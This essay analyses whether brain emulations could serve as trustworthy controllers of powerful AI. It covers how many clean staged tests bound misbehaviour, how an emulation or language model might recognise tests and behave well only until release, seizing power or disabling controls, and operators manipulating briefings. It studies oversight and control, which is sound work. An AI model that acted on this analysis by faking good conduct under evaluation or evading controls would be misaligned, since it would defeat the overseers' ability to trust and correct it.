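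Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, which discusses the view that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. He worries that this view is circular, because people already need some values to decide which conditions count as ideal. He also worries that it may give no definite answer, because different reasonable conditions might lead the same person to different conclusions. Situationism makes both worries more serious. If a lawn mower can affect whether people help an injured man, the choice of room, books and companions could affect what someone concludes after a thousand years, and whoever chooses them is partly deciding the AI's goal.

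The room also does not remove the greatest temptation. The person inside could work out that her conclusion would determine what a very powerful AI does. That is about as much power as anyone could have, and nobody could overrule her.

Christiano's proposal may have a further weakness. *An argument against indirect normativity*, a forum post, hints at a problem involving blackmail and reports that Christiano agreed it was serious, but deliberately gives no details. Yudkowsky replied that blackmail threatens many kinds of AI not designed to resist it, so the problem may not be specific to this proposal.

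### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Shulman's method depends heavily on staged tests, and simple statistics show roughly how much they can prove. Suppose an emulation goes through 3,000 independent tests without a bad act. If the true chance of a bad act in each test is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.001, or 0.1 percent. With any higher rate of bad acts, a clean record would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this value of p a 95 percent upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

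So 10,000 real decisions of the same kind could still contain about ten bad acts. The true number might be zero, but the tests cannot show that. The planners would need about 584,000 clean tests to get the upper bound low enough that the chance of one or more bad acts in 10,000 decisions is at most 5 percent.

This is still far more than anyone could learn about a living candidate. The first 3,000 hour-long tests would take her about a year and a half of full-time work, and she would remember them all. At the early prices and speed mentioned before, the same 3,000 tests on an emulation would cost $12 million to $48 million, and the full 584,000 roughly $2 billion to $9 billion.

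Running many tests on an emulation is of little use unless the tests differ. If an operator restarts the same saved state in an identical situation, and the software contains no randomness, the emulation will do the same thing every time, so repeated runs add no evidence. If the software includes random noise, repeated runs show how often chance changes the decision, but only in that one situation.

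| What the 3,000 clean tests were | Upper bound per decision | Bad acts the tests cannot rule out in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent situations | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 100 independent situations, each run 30 times identically | 3% | About 300 |
| One situation, run 3,000 times identically | 95% | About 9,500 |
| 3,000 independent situations, but 1% of real decisions are unlike any of them | 0.1% for the familiar decisions, no limit for the rest | About 110 |

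The last row is the most worrying for the planners because the tests set no limit for unfamiliar decisions. Those are likely to include the most important ones, such as the first chance to disable the controls or the first war. Designers can try to simulate such moments, but they have to guess what the moments would be like.

Operators can also fool themselves by testing too many versions. An emulation that does something bad once in 1,000 decisions has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests. If an operator makes 20 slightly different versions, all equally bad, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. Adjusting an emulation after each failure and retesting it creates the same problem. The operator should keep a separate set of tests for the final version and use it only once.

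### Whether the emulation would know

All these figures depend on the emulation mistaking each test for a real situation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe how that could fail. In their story, a company called OpenMind makes an emulation, Emma, by combining the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company often tricks her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses wrongly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again.

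Emma might realise what was happening and behave well until her release. As Bradley and Saad point out, a prisoner can have good reasons to follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims. Many of Milgram's subjects became suspicious, and an emulation would have more reason to, because it would know that its operator could stage anything.

Language models already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Models can recognise tests even though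 they usually start a conversation with no memory of earlier ones, much like an emulation freshly copied from a saved state, so erasing an emulation's memory would not be enough to hide a test from it.

If an emulation recognized half of the 3,000 tests as tests, at most 1,500 would be informative, and the upper bound would double to 0.2 percent. The tests could reveal even less than that bound implies, because the most tempting opportunities are also the most suspicious. An operator might learn a lot about how the emulation handles expenses but almost nothing about how it would handle a chance to seize power.

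The operator might be able to detect suspicion by observing the running software directly, but researchers would first have to learn which patterns of activity mean that this particular mind suspects a trick.

The operator could also keep the emulation unsure, after the tests are over, whether each opportunity is real or another test. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that an opportunity is real, and cares only about its own interests, it will take the opportunity only if the gain is more than nine times what it would lose by failing a test. This may well prevent petty abuses. But permanent control of a powerful AI could be worth more than that to an ambitious mind, and one reliable clue that the situation was real would remove the deterrent. An emulation that had to assume everything might be staged could also fail to take a real emergency seriously.

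### Who controls the situation

The more control an operator has over an emulation's situation, the less sense it makes to call the emulation the controller. The operator decides what evidence the emulation sees, which advisers it meets and when its working day ends. If the emulation reaches an unwelcome conclusion, the operator can restart it and try a different briefing.

Suppose a decent emulation would approve an unjust war in only 5 percent of the ways someone could present the case. An operator who briefs 100 copies, choosing each briefing independently, has a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one approval. The operator can then delete the other copies and publish that approval. The emulation's good character would make the decision look better than it was. The same trick works on the process Forethought recommends if one person chooses how to brief the copies.

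So the safety of the arrangement depends largely on the operators, who are biological people in a situation that nobody can reset. Many would probably work in secret, believe strongly in the project and get used to unusual orders by small steps. Situationists have good reason to worry about people working under those conditions.

One partial solution, based on Shulman's rival inspectors, is to divide control of the emulation's surroundings between organisations that do not trust each other. Each could hold one of the keys needed to start a copy, and each could inspect everything the copy sees. A record that no single organisation can alter should list every run, including those that ended in refusal. These checks make manipulation harder, but the arrangement's safety then comes from rules, keys and rival institutions. The planners could apply the same checks to a living controller, although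 she would be much harder to record in full.

### What the tests do to the emulation

If an emulation has experiences, it lives through each staged test. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. The ones most closely tied to staged tests and resets are deception, suffering, surveillance, confinement and destruction. In one stage of her training, Emma experiences about ten million years of testing while less than two years pass outside. Her copies go through about ten billion more years of it before general release. The company tests her under bereavement and betrayal because it needs to know how she will act in those conditions.

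Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. Bradley and Saad consider it reasonable to put the chance at 50 percent or more. They consider it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests matter about as much as an ordinary human's. Even a 1 percent chance of ten billion years of experience amounts to an expected 100 million years.

Bradley and Saad are sceptical of the usual defences. Keeping backups might avoid some wrongful destruction, but it means creating more minds in order to test them. Giving later copies a pleasant life does not compensate earlier ones, just as a thief cannot repay his victim by giving a present to a stranger. If every company argues that less scrupulous rivals would otherwise win, together they create the race that they all use as an excuse. Bradley and Saad leave open the possibility of ethical testing,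 but conclude that anyone who wants to create such minds has a great deal to justify first.

The most promising defence of Shulman's version is that the volunteer can consent. Emma could not agree to the process that formed her, because she did not exist before it, but a copy of a single volunteer would remember agreeing to be scanned, tested and deleted. Patients in medical trials likewise agree to receive either a drug or a placebo without knowing which. Even so, the volunteer cannot know how it feels to be such a copy, and a copy who changes her mind may have no way to leave. Honest consent also makes the tests less convincing, because a copy who remembers agreeing to staged situations will expect them.

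The moral problem also affects safety, because a copy who discovers how the operator has treated others like her has a good reason to resist. Requiring people to accept deletion also narrows the choice of candidates. It may favour calm people with unusual views about identity, or people who find it hard to refuse, and the latter could make poor controllers.

### Work that suits a resettable mind

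For narrow, repetitive work, an emulation has a real advantage over a biological person because its operators can save, test and reset it. An emulated treaty inspector who checks computer records for an hour at a time faces much the same situation every day, so thousands of varied tests could closely resemble the job. She can work openly, and the operators would have little need to deceive her beyond planting an occasional violation. They could pause and store each copy instead of deleting it, though they would then have to explain when they meant to wake her. If the tests cannot rule out ten bad acts in 10,000 decisions, and a second inspector copied from a rival's candidate would catch nine out of ten of them, about one would get through. This assumes that the two inspectors do not share blind spots.

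The controller's job is very different. Her most important decisions are rare and unlike each other, she needs to remember earlier ones, and she has the most to gain from recognising a test. An operator who knows enough to stage all her decisions accurately in advance hardly needs her judgement.

Being able to save, copy, test and reset an emulation doesn't give it an advantage over designed AI, because developers can do the same with any program. Forethought expects that developers could also design an AI to make its reasoning easy to inspect, whereas an emulation would have the original brain's structure.
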